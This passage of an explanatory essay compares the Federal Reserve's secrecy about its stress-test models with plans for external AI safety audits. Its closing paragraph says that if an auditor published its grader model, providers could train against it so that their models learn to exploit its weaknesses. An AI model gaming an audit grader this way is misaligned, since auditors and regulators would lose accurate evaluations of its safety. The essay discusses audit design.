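Private auditors will soon face the same choice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed, under a separate accord with the administration, to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The milestones it lists include internal controls and a board committee to review compliance, but not publication of the auditors' criteria or findings.

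### What the Federal Reserve publishes about its stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has argued with banks about a similar question for years. Its annual stress test estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The Fed has long published the scenario, the capital standards and each bank's results, but it kept secret much of the detail of the models it uses to estimate losses. This is almost the reverse of the AI framework, where the results are secret and the participating companies know the rules.

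The Fed traditionally stress-tested each bank's portfolio as it stood at the end of December and announced the scenario the following February, so a bank could not rearrange its loans to suit it. Commit-sample-prove follows the same order, with the commitment made before the sample is drawn.

The models need a different protection because the Fed uses similar ones every year. Suppose a published model predicts losses of 8% on loans to people with credit scores below 680 and 4% on all others. A bank with $1 billion of loans to people who score 679 could replace them with loans to people who score 681. Its estimated losses would fall from $80 million to $40 million, while its real risk would hardly change.

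The Fed gave this as one reason when it declined in 2019 to publish its models in full. Its other reason was that banks might copy the official models and neglect their own, so they would all overlook the same dangers. As a compromise, it published the range of losses its models estimated for groups of similar loans, and the losses they estimated for sample portfolios. Banks could then see roughly how the models behaved without having the formulas.

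Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed was setting binding capital requirements by a method the public had no chance to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of the models and to invite comments on them, important changes to them, and each year's scenarios. Board member Michael Barr opposed the proposal because he expected it to make the test weaker and easier to game. In February 2026 the board decided to leave the capital requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments.

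AI companies could also use the banks' strong argument that a rule that costs a company billions should be open to challenge, and that nobody can challenge a formula without seeing it. But Barr's concern applies especially strongly to AI audits that use another model as the grader. If the auditor published that grader, every provider could train against it thousands of times a day, and all their models would learn to exploit the same weaknesses. An auditor could instead publish the grading rules, the grader's measured error rate and a sample of its verdicts, much as the Fed did in 2019. The regulator could then examine the grader itself in private.
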